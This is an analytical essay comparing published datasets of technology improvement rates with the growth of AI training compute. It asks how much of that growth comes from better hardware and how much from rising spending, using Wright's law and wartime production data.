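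Koh and Magee wanted measures of "functional technological capability (as opposed to the total output or economic impact)", so they used ratios called figures of merit. For energy storage, these are watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. Koh and Magee also chose ratios because a better ratio makes new and more valuable products possible, which gives competing companies a reason to keep improving it.

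*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) applied this approach to 28 narrower groups called domains. A domain is a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Incandescent bulbs and LEDs both produce light, but they rely on different science, so they belong to separate domains. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports 71 measures for the 28 domains.

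Triulzi and Magee released the data in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (2020), adding two domains, permanent magnets and hybrid corn. The 30 domains have 398 observations in total, from 1858 to 2015. They looked for long series from credible sources, which leaves a good deal to judgement. The fuel cell series has five observations and the solar panel series has 35.

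### From a series to a rate

Solar panels appear in several of these datasets. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013.

- Fall in price: 1,910 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 2,330-fold
- Natural logarithm: ln 2,330 ≈ 7.75
- Continuous rate over 57 years: 7.75 ÷ 57 ≈ 0.136 a year
- Yearly fall in the price of a watt: 1 − exp(−0.136) ≈ 12.7%
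- Yearly rise in watts per dollar: exp(0.136) − 1 ≈ 14.6%

Farmer and Lafond use the same arithmetic on yearly data. In their model, the logarithm of this year's cost equals last year's plus a steady drift and a random shock. They estimate the drift as the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last observations because those in between cancel out. Their solar series, which starts around 1980, gives 0.10 a year.

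Triulzi and Magee instead fit a straight line to the logarithms. They keep only the points that set a new record and, where a series is long enough, only those after 1976, to match the period of their patent data. They get 0.095 for solar panels. Most of the gap between 0.136 and the two lower rates comes from the starting date, since the first calculation includes the years when satellite builders were the main customers.

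Fast rates also tend to be less certain. Farmer and Lafond found that yearly changes in cost vary more for technologies that improve faster. Their DNA sequencing series has only 13 observations, and its yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.83 around an average of 0.84. That gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.3 for the average, which is the fastest rate in the dataset.

Both groups report continuous rates, though other writers often present them as ordinary percentages. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), for example, gives the range for the MIT domains as 3.1% to 65% a year. These figures are the exponents 0.031 for electric motors and 0.651 for the information that optical cables carry over a given distance per dollar. An exponent of 0.651 means that performance rose 92% a year. The exponent for the number of transistors on a processor is 0.363, which gives a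 doubling time of 1.9 years, close to the two years of Moore's law.

### Rates that researchers predicted from patents

Long performance series exist for only a few technologies, and the domains with measured rates cover less than 15% of US patents. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) found that a measure based on a domain's patents had a correlation of 0.76 with the domain's measured improvement rate. Singh and colleagues used a later version of this idea to estimate rates for nearly all patented technology.

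Singh and colleagues started with 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The US patent office classified each one under both an American and an international system, so every pairing of an American class with an international class was a possible technology. They kept a pairing if it contained at least 100 patents and more than chance would produce. The classes for image projectors and electrical switchboards shared two patents, compared with about nine expected by chance, so they rejected that pairing. This left 1,757 domains containing 97% of the patents.

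The next step was to measure how central each domain's patents were in the network of citations. A central patent lies on many of the chains of citations that connect other patents. The researchers scored centrality from 0 to 1 by comparing the real network with 1,000 versions in which they had shuffled the citations. They then converted each domain's average score, X, into a rate:

k = exp(6.217 × X − 4.974) × a correction for averaging in logarithms

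The two numbers come from fitting the formula to the 30 domains with measured rates. Raising a domain's centrality by 0.1 multiplies its predicted rate by about 1.9.

The measured rates are exponents, so the predicted rates must be too. This supports reading the fastest predicted rate, 228.8%, as a growth factor of 9.9.

There are other reasons to be cautious about that top figure of 2.288. It is far above 0.651, the fastest measured rate in the data behind the formula. The 20 domains with the fastest predicted rates all involve software, which none of the 30 measured domains does. When Triulzi and Magee compared measured rates with predictions from a closely related formula, the predicted rate for electronic computation was 1.02 and the measured rate was 0.33.

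Individual predictions also depend on how researchers count patents that belong to several domains. Singh and colleagues assigned each of these to its largest domain. Counting them in every domain changed the average rate by only half a percentage point but changed the rates of some domains by more than 60 points, so the overall distribution is more reliable than any one entry. The entries also have no units, because the method predicts how fast a technology improves without specifying what is improving.

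### How fast technologies improve

The table shows the published rates as continuous rates, except those from Koh and Magee, who report "annual progress" in per cent, which could be either a continuous or a year-over-year rate. The choice would make little difference to their results. Their fastest measure, at 36.8%, would have an annual growth factor of 1.37 if the rate is year-over-year and 1.44 if it is continuous.

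| Dataset | Number of series or domains | Slowest to fastest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond, cost per unit | 53 | 0.01–0.84 | 0.07 |
| Koh and Magee, energy | 8 | 0.03–0.13 | 0.04 |
| Koh and Magee, information | 6 | 0.19–0.37 | 0.24 |
| Triulzi and Magee, measured domains | 30 | 0.01–0.65 | 0.15 |
| Singh and colleagues, predicted from patents | 1,757 | 0.02–2.29 | 0.12 |

The last median comes from the curve that Singh and colleagues fitted to their results. Their mean is higher, at 0.19, because a few domains improve very fast. About 83% of the domains have a rate below 0.25.

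The median technology in these datasets takes from three years (information technology) to more than 15 (energy) to double its performance per unit of resource. Most of this spread reflects which technologies each group could find data for. Koh and Magee found fewer published measures of progress for energy than for information technology, and thought this was natural because people have less need to track slow changes carefully. If that is generally true, datasets of measured rates contain too many fast technologies. The lower median of the patent-based estimates, 0.12 against 0.15, fits this explanation but only weakly supports it, because the predictions are rough.

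### Measures that include size

None of these datasets measures performance by total output or the number of units in service, but some of their measures still depend on the size of the machine. At least eight of the 30 measures that Triulzi and Magee list have no price, weight, volume or area in the denominator, including transistors per chip, light per LED lamp, calculations per second for a computer, and passenger-miles per hour for an aircraft. On this last measure, a larger aircraft counts as better even if it costs proportionately more.

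Koh and Magee justify measures such as calculations per second (output divided by time) and watts (energy divided by time) by treating time as the limited resource. But two identical machines together do twice as much per hour as one, so dividing by time doesn't remove the effect of size the way dividing by money or weight does.

Koh and Magee's data on power lines show how much faster performance can grow than performance per dollar. Their measure, powered distance, is the power a line carries multiplied by the distance it carries it. Between 1889 and 2005 it grew 13.2% a year, but powered distance per dollar of construction cost grew only 4.3% a year, which implies that the cost of the leading lines rose 8–9% a year. In logarithms, about a third of the growth in powered distance came from getting more for each dollar and the rest from building more expensive lines. Koh and Magee say their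 cost estimates have low reliability, but they think the slower growth per dollar is real. The gap was much smaller for computers, where calculations per second grew 36.8% a year and calculations per second per dollar grew 30.9%.

These measures at least describe a single machine or line, so the figure for aircraft, for example, does not depend on how many are in service.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps ahead of past trends in its investigation of discontinuous progress. It used a broader set of measures, including some records of size and speed. A size record rises whenever someone builds something bigger, whatever it costs, so it doesn't distinguish better engineering from a larger budget. This matters less for finding jumps than for comparing rates.

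Some of the same data appear in AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), which covers 11 series. They contain 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus. AI Impacts identified these by eye and chose the series as examples of progress stopping, so they don't show how common plateaus are. But if a technology's progress does stop and start, a rate taken from a short series might describe only one period of progress, and many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 observations. Koh and Magee found steady exponential growth in nearly all of their much longer series, perhaps partly because their curves switch to a new device when an old one stops improving.

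### Objections to the measures

The most common complaint about these datasets, shared by the people who built them, is that the product counted as one unit changes over time. Farmer and Lafond regard electricity as a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same every year. Making power stations cleaner and safer costs money, though, and the price of a kilowatt-hour reflects that cost but not the benefits. Television sets are a bad case because they have improved enormously, yet each still counts as one unit. A transistor in a modern chip also differs from the separate component that people bought in the 1960s.

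Farmer and Lafond write that dropping every questionable series would have left them with little data. They tested removing some of these series, and their basic results held. But those results concern how well past trends predict future costs, and a series can be easy to forecast even if it leaves out most of the improvement in a product.

Koh and Magee found that the power per dollar of engines hardly rose in the 60 years before their study, the only clear levelling-off among their 14 measures. They suggest that fuel efficiency, noise limits and emission controls had added to the cost. Engines may have kept improving in ways that appear in this ratio only as higher cost. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) compares ways to measure technical advance and makes a related criticism, that a method can give a distorted rate of progress if it ignores the correlations between a technology's characteristics.

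Singh and colleagues assume that the choice of measure has little effect on the rate, because earlier work found similar rates for different measures in the same domain. Power lines are a clear counterexample, since the rates for two measures of the same function differ by a factor of three.

The choice of category can matter just as much. In energy stored per kilogram, the best batteries improved by 2.8% a year, while flywheels improved by 11.1% and capacitors by 14.8%. Yet capacitors stored about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as the best batteries. An improvement rate is relative to a technology's own starting level, so a technology that improves quickly can still be far worse than one that improves slowly.

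## Which part of compute growth such a dataset could include

The technology datasets mostly contain measures of performance per unit of a limited resource, in units that stay the same for many years. Of the seven measures that describe the growth in training compute, two fit this pattern and four don't. The seventh, speed per chip, fits only the looser practice used for the MIT data, which also includes measures of a single machine.

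| Measure | Growth per year | Continuous rate | Could a dataset include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | 4.2–5× | 1.44–1.61 | No | It is a total, which rises when a developer buys more chips or runs them for longer |
| Dollars per training run | 2.4–3.5× | 0.88–1.25 | No | It is the amount of a resource used, not what the resource yields |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.52 | No | It is a quantity bought |
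| Training time | 1.53× | 0.43 | No | It is the amount of a resource used |
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 0.34 | Doubtful | It describes one device and ignores the device's price |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.40–1.49× | 0.34–0.40 | Yes | It is performance per unit of money |
| FLOP per joule | 1.34× | 0.29 | Yes | It is performance per unit of energy |

The rates for the number of chips, training time and speed per chip come from Epoch AI's measurements of frontier models since 2018. The energy rate comes from Pilz and colleagues.

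A developer can use more chips or train for longer without any improvement in technology, so neither growth rate belongs in the dataset. A longer run is arguably a step backwards, since Koh and Magee treat time as a limited resource. The size of these rates would not reveal the mistake of including them. Among the 30 domains that Triulzi and Magee measured, growth in the number of chips, at 0.52, would rank second, just ahead of wireless communication, and growth in training time would rank fifth.

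Triulzi and Magee include calculations per second for computers and transistors per chip for processors, which sets a precedent for including FLOP/s per chip. Its growth rate depends heavily on which chips we count. Pilz and colleagues found that FLOP/s per chip grew 1.6× a year in the leading AI supercomputers, but they cite rates of 1.28× (32-bit) and 1.38× (16-bit) for AI chips in general. They attribute the difference to the leading systems using the best chips available. Part of the growth also comes from buying more expensive chips.

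FLOP/s per dollar is the best candidate. Benson and Magee define a performance measure for these datasets as one that includes the factors affecting a buyer's decision, and give watts per dollar for solar panels as an example. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year covers only twelve quarters and depends partly on a 4-bit format that doesn't do the same job as 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit trend for Nvidia's data-centre chips, about 41% a year over 18 years, is a better entry. Nagy and colleagues would also have wanted ten years of production figures, but Epoch AI starts its sales series in 2023 because the earlier data are sparse.

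FLOP per joule is the same as FLOP/s per watt, since a watt is a joule per second. Pilz and colleagues divided each system's peak speed by the peak power its data centre needs, including cooling and power conversion. This ratio grew 1.34× a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25–1.43×. Nearly all the improvement came from the chips. At that rate, a given computing speed takes about 25% less power each year.

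Six years is a short series, but a longer one for traditional supercomputers shows a similar rate of improvement. The energy efficiency of the best machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, or 1.31× a year. Better energy efficiency accounts for about a third of the growth in the speed of AI supercomputers and greater power use for the rest, which is similar to the split between better hardware and more spending.

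### The rates in the datasets' own units

Price-performance growth of 49% a year equals a continuous rate of ln 1.49 = 0.40. Among the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept, this rate would rank fifth, behind DNA sequencing, hard drives, transistors and memory chips and ahead of laser diodes. It would also rank fifth among the 30 MIT domains, behind optical communication (0.65), wireless communication (0.50), MRI scanners (0.48) and memory chips (0.43).

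The 16-bit rate of 0.34 would rank sixth in the first dataset and ninth in the second, next to electronic computation at 0.33. The rate for FLOP per joule, 0.29, would be the same as that for genome sequencing in the MIT data. AI hardware therefore improves quickly compared with technology in general, but at a fairly normal rate for computing hardware.

The patent-based estimates lead to a similar answer. Singh and colleagues use a rate of 0.365 for integrated circuits, and only 201 of their 1,757 domains have higher rates. A rate of 0.40 would fall in that group, and 0.34 would fall just outside it.

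Training compute growth of 5× a year is a continuous rate of 1.61, two and a half times the fastest rate in the MIT data. Singh and colleagues do predict some rates this high, but they label their exponents "percentage change per annum", and comparing them with ordinary percentages gives the wrong ranking.

| Rate and list | Correct entry (continuous rate × 100) | Place | Mistaken entry (ordinary percentage) | Place |
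|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute at 5× a year, predicted domains | 161 | 17th | 400 | 1st |
| Training compute at 4.2× a year, predicted domains | 144 | 20th | 320 | 1st |
| FLOP/s per dollar at 1.49× a year, measured domains | 40 | 5th | 49 | 3rd |

The mistake affects the fastest rates most, because the gap between the two conventions widens as rates increase, but it can also reverse the order of two moderate rates. Singh and colleagues give semiconductor devices a rate of 42.6, which is 53% a year. AI chips, at 49% a year, seem to improve faster than semiconductor devices if we compare 49 with 42.6, but they improve more slowly when we compare 49% with 53%.

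Moore's law appears in both conventions. Farmer and Lafond describe a doubling of transistors every two years as an annual rate of about 40%, which is an ordinary percentage. Singh and colleagues use 36.5% for integrated circuits, but this is an exponent and means a doubling every 1.9 years, so their rate is slightly higher despite the smaller number.

Even with the correct units, training compute's 17th place is not meaningful. The predictions at the top of that list are the least reliable, and the ranking would still compare a total with rates of improvement per unit.

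### Comparisons with Moore's law

OpenAI published the best-known comparison of this kind in May 2018. The original wording, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for the compute used in the largest training runs and 18 months for Moore's law. It says that compute had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, while growth at the pace of Moore's law would have been 12-fold. The corrected version, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), gives doubling times of 3.4 months and two years, and 7-fold growth at the pace of Moore's law.

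The correction made the gap look bigger, since 300,000 is 25,000 times 12 but about 43,000 times 7. Both versions of Moore's law are in common use. The two-year version comes from Moore's own prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, while the 18-month version usually refers to computing speed. Both describe a single chip, whereas OpenAI's trend adds up the work of all the chips over a whole training run.

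In OpenAI's worked examples, AlexNet trained on two graphics cards in 2012, while Xception, a Google image-recognition network from 2016, trained on 60.

- Number of cards: from 2 to 60, a 30-fold rise
- Running time: from 5.5 days to 30, a 5.5-fold rise
- Speed per card: from 1.58 to 8.5 trillion FLOP/s, a 5.4-fold rise

Together, these factors increased compute 880-fold. On a logarithmic scale, half of the increase came from more cards, a quarter from longer training and a quarter from faster cards. Speed per card is the only one of the three that resembles what Moore's law describes. At least for this pair of models, it rose about 1.5× a year, between the two versions of the law (1.41× and 1.59×).

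OpenAI attributed the trend partly to custom chips, but mainly to researchers learning to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. News coverage could easily leave out this distinction. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) compared the compute trend with the number of transistors per square inch, which is a figure of merit and even less like a total.

Total training compute can grow as fast as hardware improves if budgets stay roughly constant. This may explain OpenAI's finding that training compute kept pace with Moore's law until 2012. Comparing compute growth with the hardware trend became misleading only when developers started spending much more on each run.

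*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, calls the compute trend "AI Moore's Law" and describes a response by Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Carey calculated that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than training compute, and concluded that the trend came mostly from firms spending more. If this ratio compares doubling times, better hardware accounted for 8% to 25% of the growth on a log scale. Carey's figures were for computer chips in general, as the post's author acknowledged in the comments, so they may understate progress in AI chips.

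Later articles still compare a total amount of compute with a property of hardware. DataHub's *The trillion fold rise* plots FLOP per model since the 1950s and contrasts the steep part of the curve with the pace of Moore's law. Chang's *The Great Divergence*, written for the chip company MediaTek, compares growing demand for AI compute with the number of transistors on a chip.

CryptoSlate's *AI growth outpaces Moore’s Law, soaring beyond traditional limits* also reports that the cost of training an image-recognition model to 93% accuracy fell from about $2,323 in 2017 to just over $12 in 2018. This measure is more suitable because the cost of a fixed result is a unit cost, which a dataset could include in principle. But it covers a single year, and the fall presumably reflects better algorithms as well as better hardware.

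Pilz and colleagues more carefully compare the speed of leading AI supercomputers, which grew 2.5× a year, with that of the top machine on the Top500 list, which grew 1.45× a year from 1994 to 2023. Both figures are for whole machines, but the first is in 16-bit arithmetic and the second in 64-bit. They give chips designed for AI and faster growth in investment as likely reasons for the gap. The AI supercomputers' speed per dollar of hardware grew only 1.32× a year, slower than the Top500 rate, which is not adjusted for cost.

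### Parallel training as a technical advance

The best argument for including the number of chips is that developers need more than money to use more of them. In data parallelism, the most common way to divide training among chips, each chip calculates corrections to the model from different examples, and the chips combine their results before the next step. They lose time exchanging numbers and waiting for the slowest chip. Processing more examples per step also brings diminishing returns, because the extra examples mostly repeat information from the others.

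These limits held back the early growth in training compute. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics cards because few researchers had the infrastructure for more. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and diminishing returns made bigger runs less worthwhile. Methods for training on very large batches of examples, along with faster connections between chips, then raised the limits. Even with an unlimited budget, a developer in 2015 probably couldn't have used 10,000 chips effectively in one run.

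Some of the growth after 2016 was easier to achieve than it looks. One of OpenAI's largest examples is Google's automated search for network designs, which ran 800 graphics cards for 28 days. The search trained 12,800 separate networks, each using about a third as much compute as AlexNet. Chips training separate networks exchange little data, so using 800 of them this way is much simpler than using 800 to train a single network.

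Governments had also paid to connect tens of thousands of chips in one machine years before companies trained commercial models at that scale. Pilz and colleagues count 48,000 AI chips in Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer from 2013, and 27,648 in Summit, which had the most of any leading AI supercomputer at the start of 2019. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 in March 2025, and its engineers faced a harder problem.

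The MIT data partly support the objection, because they include calculations per second for a computer, and an AI supercomputer is arguably one computer. The speed of AI supercomputers grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, which would be faster than in any domain that Triulzi and Magee measured. But this kind of measure works only if the machine's price stays fairly steady. In Koh and Magee's data on computers, dividing by cost made little difference, whereas for AI supercomputers it cuts the continuous rate from 0.92 to 0.27.

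A fairer way to credit parallel training is to measure what the whole cluster achieves for its price:

Achieved FLOP/s per dollar = (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation) ÷ cost of the whole cluster

Better methods for parallel training raise this ratio by keeping more chips busy or by reducing the networking each chip needs. Buying more of the same chips at the same utilisation leaves the ratio unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow in the same proportion. Existing datasets already include composite measures like this, such as the MIT measure for 3D printing, which multiplies speed by build volume, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost.

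Multiplying the 1.32× growth in the supercomputers' peak speed per dollar by Epoch AI's 1.1× growth in utilisation gives a rough estimate that achieved FLOP/s per dollar grows 1.45× a year, or between 1.32× and 1.58× over the 90% interval for utilisation. This is a continuous rate of 0.37, with a range of 0.27 to 0.46. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the continuous rate for training compute, which grows 5× a year.

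This estimate combines two different samples, and it may miss progress in networking. Where owners hadn't published a cost, Pilz and colleagues adapted Cottier and colleagues' formula, which adds a fixed 23% for the network. If they kept that allowance, their series can't show whether larger clusters need more or less networking per chip. Epoch AI's price-performance series can't either, because it uses only the chip's price and peak speed. Epoch AI warns that networking, memory and the design of the whole rack can make real performance per dollar quite different from its figures.

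No long series of achieved FLOP per dollar seems to exist. The data from Pilz and colleagues begin in 2019, and the utilisation figures cover too few models to establish a trend. The Top500 list goes back to 1993 and ranks machines by the speed they achieve on a standard calculation, but it doesn't record their prices. Utilisation also can't be a lasting source of improvement, because it can't exceed 100%. If it started at 30% and grew 1.1× a year, it would reach that limit in under 13 years.

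The ratio also misses one benefit of better parallel methods. Suppose 1,000 chips achieve 40% utilisation, and 16,000 of the same chips would achieve only 10% with older methods but 40% with newer ones. A developer who moves to the larger cluster with the newer methods pays 16 times as much for 16 times the computation, so achieved FLOP per dollar doesn't change. With the older methods, the same money would have bought only four times the computation.

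A series that tracked clusters of 16,000 chips would therefore record a fourfold improvement, which could reasonably be included in a technology dataset. The log shares count this improvement as spending, because they compare computation with money and don't account for what the money would have bought without the new methods. This is a good reason not to read spending's share of about three quarters as the part of compute growth that needed no engineering. But the fourfold gain can happen only once at that size, because it is complete when the large cluster is as efficient as the small one.

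The developer in this example still has to buy 16,000 chips. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in 2018, when it predicted that cost would eventually limit growth through parallelism and that physics would limit chip efficiency. Once a developer can use 32,000 chips as efficiently as 16,000, doubling the cluster again doubles both the computation and the cost.

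## Whether the spending itself makes hardware cheaper

Arithmetically, spending accounts for about three quarters of compute growth and better hardware for a quarter, but this split doesn't show why the hardware improved. Chip makers get better at making chips as they make more of them, and they fund research from sales, so developers' spending may have lowered the price of computing. If it did, some of the growth credited to hardware is due to spending. Cheaper computing may also lead developers to spend more, and a rush of orders can raise chip prices.

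### Wright's law and Sahal's identity

The argument for crediting spending starts from Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production:

c = c₀ × (Z ÷ Z₀)^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, Z is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), c₀ and Z₀ are their starting values, and b measures how strongly production reduces cost. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's aircraft had a learning rate of about 20%, so b was about 0.32.

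The alternative is that cost falls at a steady rate, μ, as time passes:

c = c₀ × exp(−μ × t)

Under Wright's law, ordering more chips makes them cheaper sooner, whereas under the second formula the price falls at the same pace however many chips people buy.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two are indistinguishable if production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production grows at a continuous rate r, and that cost depends only on time:

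- Cumulative production: Z = Z₀ × exp(r × t)
- Rearranged for time: t = ln(Z ÷ Z₀) ÷ r
- Substituted into the cost formula: c = c₀ × (Z ÷ Z₀)^(−μ ÷ r)

The last line is Wright's law with b = μ ÷ r, although production had no effect on cost.

Real data follow this identity closely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated b for 51 products. The cost of transistors fell at a continuous rate of 0.498 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.582, a ratio of 0.86, and the fitted b was 0.85. For solar panels, the ratio and the fitted b were both 0.38. For neoprene rubber, the fitted b implies that cost falls 63% with each doubling of cumulative production. That seems far too much to credit to experience. The estimate is so high because neoprene production was growing very slowly while its cost fell, whatever the reason.

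When Nagy and colleagues compared forecasting rules, Wright's law did best, but assuming a steady yearly decline in cost did almost as well. A formula that included both production and time fitted past data well but forecast badly, which they took as a sign of how hard it is to separate learning from outside causes.

### A learning rate for AI chips

Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year and that their performance per dollar grows 1.49×. If both trends were steady, cumulative production would also grow 2.5× a year, and Sahal's identity would give:

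- r = ln 2.5 = 0.916
- μ = ln 1.49 = 0.399
- b = 0.399 ÷ 0.916 = 0.435
- Learning rate = 1 − 2^(−0.435) ≈ 26%

A learning rate of 26% is plausible for an electronic product, slightly above the 23% for solar panels in the data from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues and well below the 38% for memory chips. But the calculation would also give 26% if there were no learning. If chips improve 1.49× a year whatever anyone buys, and buyers spend 1.68× as much each year, the computing power sold grows 1.49 × 1.68 = 2.5× a year, which again gives a learning rate of 26%. Better chips add to the computing power sold, so this measure of production already includes the improvement it is supposed to explain.

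The inputs also cover different periods, 2023 to 2025 for the price-performance trend and only since 2024 for Epoch AI's 2.5×. Sales of computing power grew roughly 6× in 2023, when price-performance was nearly flat. The learning rate changes a great deal depending on the inputs used.

| Growth in computing power | Growth in performance per dollar | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (quarterly sales since 2024) | 1.49× (2023–2025) | 26% |
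| 2.5× (quarterly sales since 2024) | 1.40× (number format roughly fixed) | 22% |
| 3.3× (total capacity since 2022) | 1.49× (2023–2025) | 21% |
| 6× (quarterly sales in 2023) | 1.06× (2023 to mid-2024) | 2% |
| 2.5× (quarterly sales since 2024) | 2× (mid-2024 to end of 2025) | 41% |

The last two rows are far apart because performance per dollar rises when a new generation of chips arrives. Nvidia presumably began designing Blackwell before most of the 2023 sales, so those sales can't explain much of its improvement. Detecting a stable learning rate would require data from several generations, and the sales data cover only one large change.

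A single chip generation provides a cleaner test because its design hardly changes. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Nvidia had sold about 95,000 H100 and H200 chips by the end of March 2023 and 3.6 million by the end of 2024, more than five doublings. Their price fell only about 13% between 2023 and 2025, or about 3% per doubling before inflation. Nvidia's production costs may have fallen faster, with the company keeping the difference, but the price determines how much computation a developer can buy. If spending makes computing much cheaper, it probably does so mainly by funding the next design.

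*From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, makes a similar distinction. A learning curve for one product reflects standardisation and economies of scale, while an experience curve for a whole industry also reflects new generations of technology and changes in market structure. The 26% figure for AI chips describes an experience curve.

### Evidence from war production

To separate the effect of production from the effect of time, researchers need a case where production rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War, when the army's needs determined most orders and output climbed quickly, levelled off and then fell. Ford's monthly output of M-20 armoured cars, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following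 spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

The researchers estimated how costs changed with cumulative production and with time. The time trend covers improvements that didn't depend on how many units of a product had already been made, such as better management across the economy or knowledge from other industries.

| Wartime data | Number of series | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
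|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer concluded that experience and time mattered about equally. Different assumptions about how much each industry had produced before the war raised the share due to time to at most about 70%. Experience therefore explains between about 30% and 67% of the decline in these data.

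This is the best evidence that demand can lower costs, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared when the researchers let each branch have its own time trend. The effect on labour hours remained, but those data come mostly from aircraft, whose costs were falling unusually fast.

Applying the result to chips is harder still. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas much of the progress in AI chips comes from new designs. Lafond and colleagues cite earlier research on memory chips in which experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. They also lacked monthly data on research spending for each product, so some of the gains that appear to come from experience could come from research.

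### The research behind Moore's law

Steady hardware improvement may itself depend on someone spending more. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (The Register, 2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year. Moore's law held for decades because chip companies kept increasing their research effort.

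This weakens the idea that hardware improves on a schedule of its own. It also supports crediting spending for the improvement, since chip companies need revenue to pay those researchers. But for most of the period, that revenue came mainly from buyers of ordinary computers and phones, not from AI developers, and AI chips benefited from manufacturing methods developed for those products. The study measures transistor density, which is only one factor in how much computing a dollar buys.

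### Cheaper computing and scarce chips

Better hardware may cause some of the growth in spending. In an economic model by William Nordhaus, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer use, the effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1%. When computing gets cheaper, total spending stays the same if the elasticity is 1 and rises if it is above 1.

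Grok 4's training run cost about $500 million. If price-performance improved 1.4× a year, the same computation would have cost about $10 billion at 2016 prices. If xAI would still have spent $500 million at those prices and trained a much smaller model, the elasticity is 1, and the split between spending and hardware needs no adjustment. If it would have spent less, because the smaller model wouldn't have been worth $500 million, then cheaper hardware caused some of the spending.

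Nobody seems to have measured how strongly spending on training compute responds to price, but recent spending has clearly depended on more than price. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024, while performance per dollar hardly changed. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $102.3 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. This growth more likely came from the success of ChatGPT, which made computing more valuable to buyers.

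When suppliers can't expand quickly, some of the money from such a surge goes into higher chip prices and profit margins. Besides the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page identifies advanced packaging (joining the processor and its memory in one unit) as a bottleneck on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page still described demand as outstripping supply in November 2026.

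The effect on the measured trend could be large. If strong demand let a chip maker raise its margin from 60% to 75% over five years, the same chip would cost 1.6 times as much, which would reduce the growth in performance per dollar by a factor of 1.10 a year. If measured growth were 1.40× a year, underlying growth would then be 1.54×. Some of the spending would have bought no extra computation, so the standard split would overstate the contribution of spending and understate that of hardware. If the shortage later eased and margins fell, measured hardware progress would be faster than underlying progress.

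### A low and a high case for spending

If compute grows 4.2× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.40× a year, then before adjusting for these effects, spending accounts for 77% of compute growth on a log scale and better hardware for 23%.

For the high case, suppose that experience caused as much of the improvement in AI chips as it did in the wartime data. Between 30% and 67% of hardware's share then moves to spending. For the low case, suppose that experience had no effect, that the elasticity of demand is 1.5, and that margins rose as in the example above. Hardware's share is then the elasticity multiplied by the logarithm of underlying hardware growth, divided by the logarithm of compute growth:

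1.5 × ln 1.54 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 45%

| Assumption | Spending | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| High case: experience caused 67% of hardware improvement | 92% | 8% |
| Experience caused 30% of hardware improvement | 84% | 16% |
| No effects in either direction | 77% | 23% |
| Rising margins hid some hardware improvement | 70% | 30% |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 65% | 35% |
| Low case: rising margins and an elasticity of 1.5 | 55% | 45% |

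Spending remains the larger factor throughout, but more extreme assumptions would change the result. With an elasticity of 2 and the same rise in margins, hardware's share would be 60%. If all hardware progress depended on money from chip buyers, spending's share would be 100%.

The high case has more evidence because it uses measured effects, though for very different products. The low case depends on an assumed elasticity and an assumed rise in margins, and spending jumped while prices were flat, which suggests that price was not the main influence on demand in those years. But the H100's price fell only slightly over five doublings, so 92% looks too high as well. The effects also partly offset each other, so 77% is a reasonable central estimate.

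The high case also includes the effect of spending beyond frontier training runs. Chip makers gain experience and revenue from every customer, and Epoch AI notes that organisations other than the leading AI companies use much of the world's AI computing capacity. The high case therefore describes what happens when the whole industry's spending grows together. A single developer that doubled its own training budget would have a much smaller effect on chip prices.

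## What happens to compute growth when spending stops rising

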